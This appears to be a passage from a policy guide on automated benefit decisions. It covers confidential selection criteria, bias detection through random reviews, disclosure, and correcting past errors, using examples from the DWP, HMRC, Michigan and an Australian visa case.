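Checks may become easier to evade as an operator reveals more about them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes this argument about a machine-learning model it is testing in 2026. The model selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. Staff make the decisions, but the department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

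The argument is reasonable for some criteria. If the hardship fund announced that it detects forged bank statements by checking for a particular font, forgers would change the font. The argument is much weaker for characteristics that people can't easily change, such as age, and it doesn't apply to the conditions for payment. The fund wants applicants to know that they need a document from the past 60 days, because supplying a genuine one isn't gaming the system.

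Secrecy also makes bias harder to detect. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that the DWP's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. According to its research, only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, so most of the people reviewed go through the process unnecessarily. The DWP replies that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion.

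Neither figure shows how well a model selects claims. To measure that, the department would also have to review some claims at random. If 21 percent of the model's selections contained errors, compared with 10 percent of randomly chosen claims, using the model would find errors about twice as often. If both rates were 21 percent, the model would add nothing. Random reviews are also hard to game, and they reveal errors among people whom the model never selects. Without them, the department would find errors mainly in the groups it already suspects, and could take this as confirmation of its suspicions.

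For each group, an operator can publish the selection rate and the share of reviews that find errors without revealing how to avoid selection. It can give the exact criteria to an independent auditor and tell each person afterwards which fact in their claim staff questioned. It should at least disclose that it uses automation. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed on their websites that they did so.

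### Correcting past decisions

Once the fund confirms an error, it should first stop making the same decision, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause. It can then use the log to list every case the error might have affected, based on the model version, prompt, dates and document type. The list should include people who didn't complain. In March 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* criticised four Australian agencies for failings that included not correcting large-scale errors on their own initiative.

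If the error was in the code, the fund can correct the code and rerun the cases, but it must use the rules and the date that applied originally. Otherwise, a document that was 12 days old when the person applied will now be more than 60 days old, and the corrected system will refuse the application again. If the model misread documents, caseworkers should read the originals, since a new model may make the same mistake.

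The hostel error is harder to correct because many of the refusals were valid under the published rules. The model was unfair because it waived the document requirement for other people. About 1,065 of the 3,000 hostel residents who apply in a year are refused. The fund can run each of those files five times with the original address and five times with the address of a private flat, which takes 10,650 runs. If the model consistently refuses the first version and approves the second, the address made the difference.

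The fund should pay those applicants, because it can't fairly enforce a requirement only against people in hostels and can't go back and enforce it against everyone else. The earlier test suggests there are at most about 135 such cases, which would cost $81,000. If the law doesn't allow payment without the document, the fund can ask these applicants for one that was valid when they applied. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the fund can't identify them this way and should ask all 1,065.

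People shouldn't have to apply again to receive money the fund owes them. HMRC restored many payments automatically and backdated them, but it offered compensation for distress or further losses only to people who could show they had suffered them. By April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, out of more than 14,000 who were eligible. HMRC cited the low figure as a sign of how claimants had experienced the process, but the figure may be low partly because few people knew they could claim or thought it worthwhile.

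If the fund is a public body, it may have a legal duty to recover payments it made by mistake. If it has a choice, it should usually let honest applicants keep the $600, since the fund made the mistake and they have probably spent the money on the emergency. It should still record these payments as errors, or its figures will overstate the system's accuracy.

A correction also has to reach every other system that used the original decision, including the files of any debt collector working for the fund. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had paid $722,093 in refunds by spring 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency later announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. But in 2021, a woman told Bridge Michigan that the state was still taking money from her after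 clearing her of fraud.

The fund should keep the original reason and add the corrected one as a new entry. Overwriting the original would break the hash chain and destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

| | Original entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 March | 2 September |
| Decision | Refuse | Pay $600 |
| Reason | Required document missing | The model waived this requirement when the address was a private flat |
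| Decided by | Model, with its exact version | Caseworker, with the test results attached |
| Replaces | Nothing | The entry of 14 March |

The payment software has to read both the correction and the reason for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a case in which software acted without the reason. An Australian tribunal overturned the refusal of a protection visa for a man the report calls Mr D and sent his case back to the immigration department. A second division of the tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded "no jurisdiction" but not the reason, so its software treated his application to the tribunal as invalid and automatically cancelled the temporary visa that let him work.

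Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, but staff told Mr D to apply for a new visa and then rejected two applications. His family lost its only income for more than two months. The department already had information showing that the cancellation was unlawful, but staff didn't check it. A caseworker at the fund who receives evidence that an automated decision is wrong should be able to suspend the decision immediately, before the applicant has to appeal.
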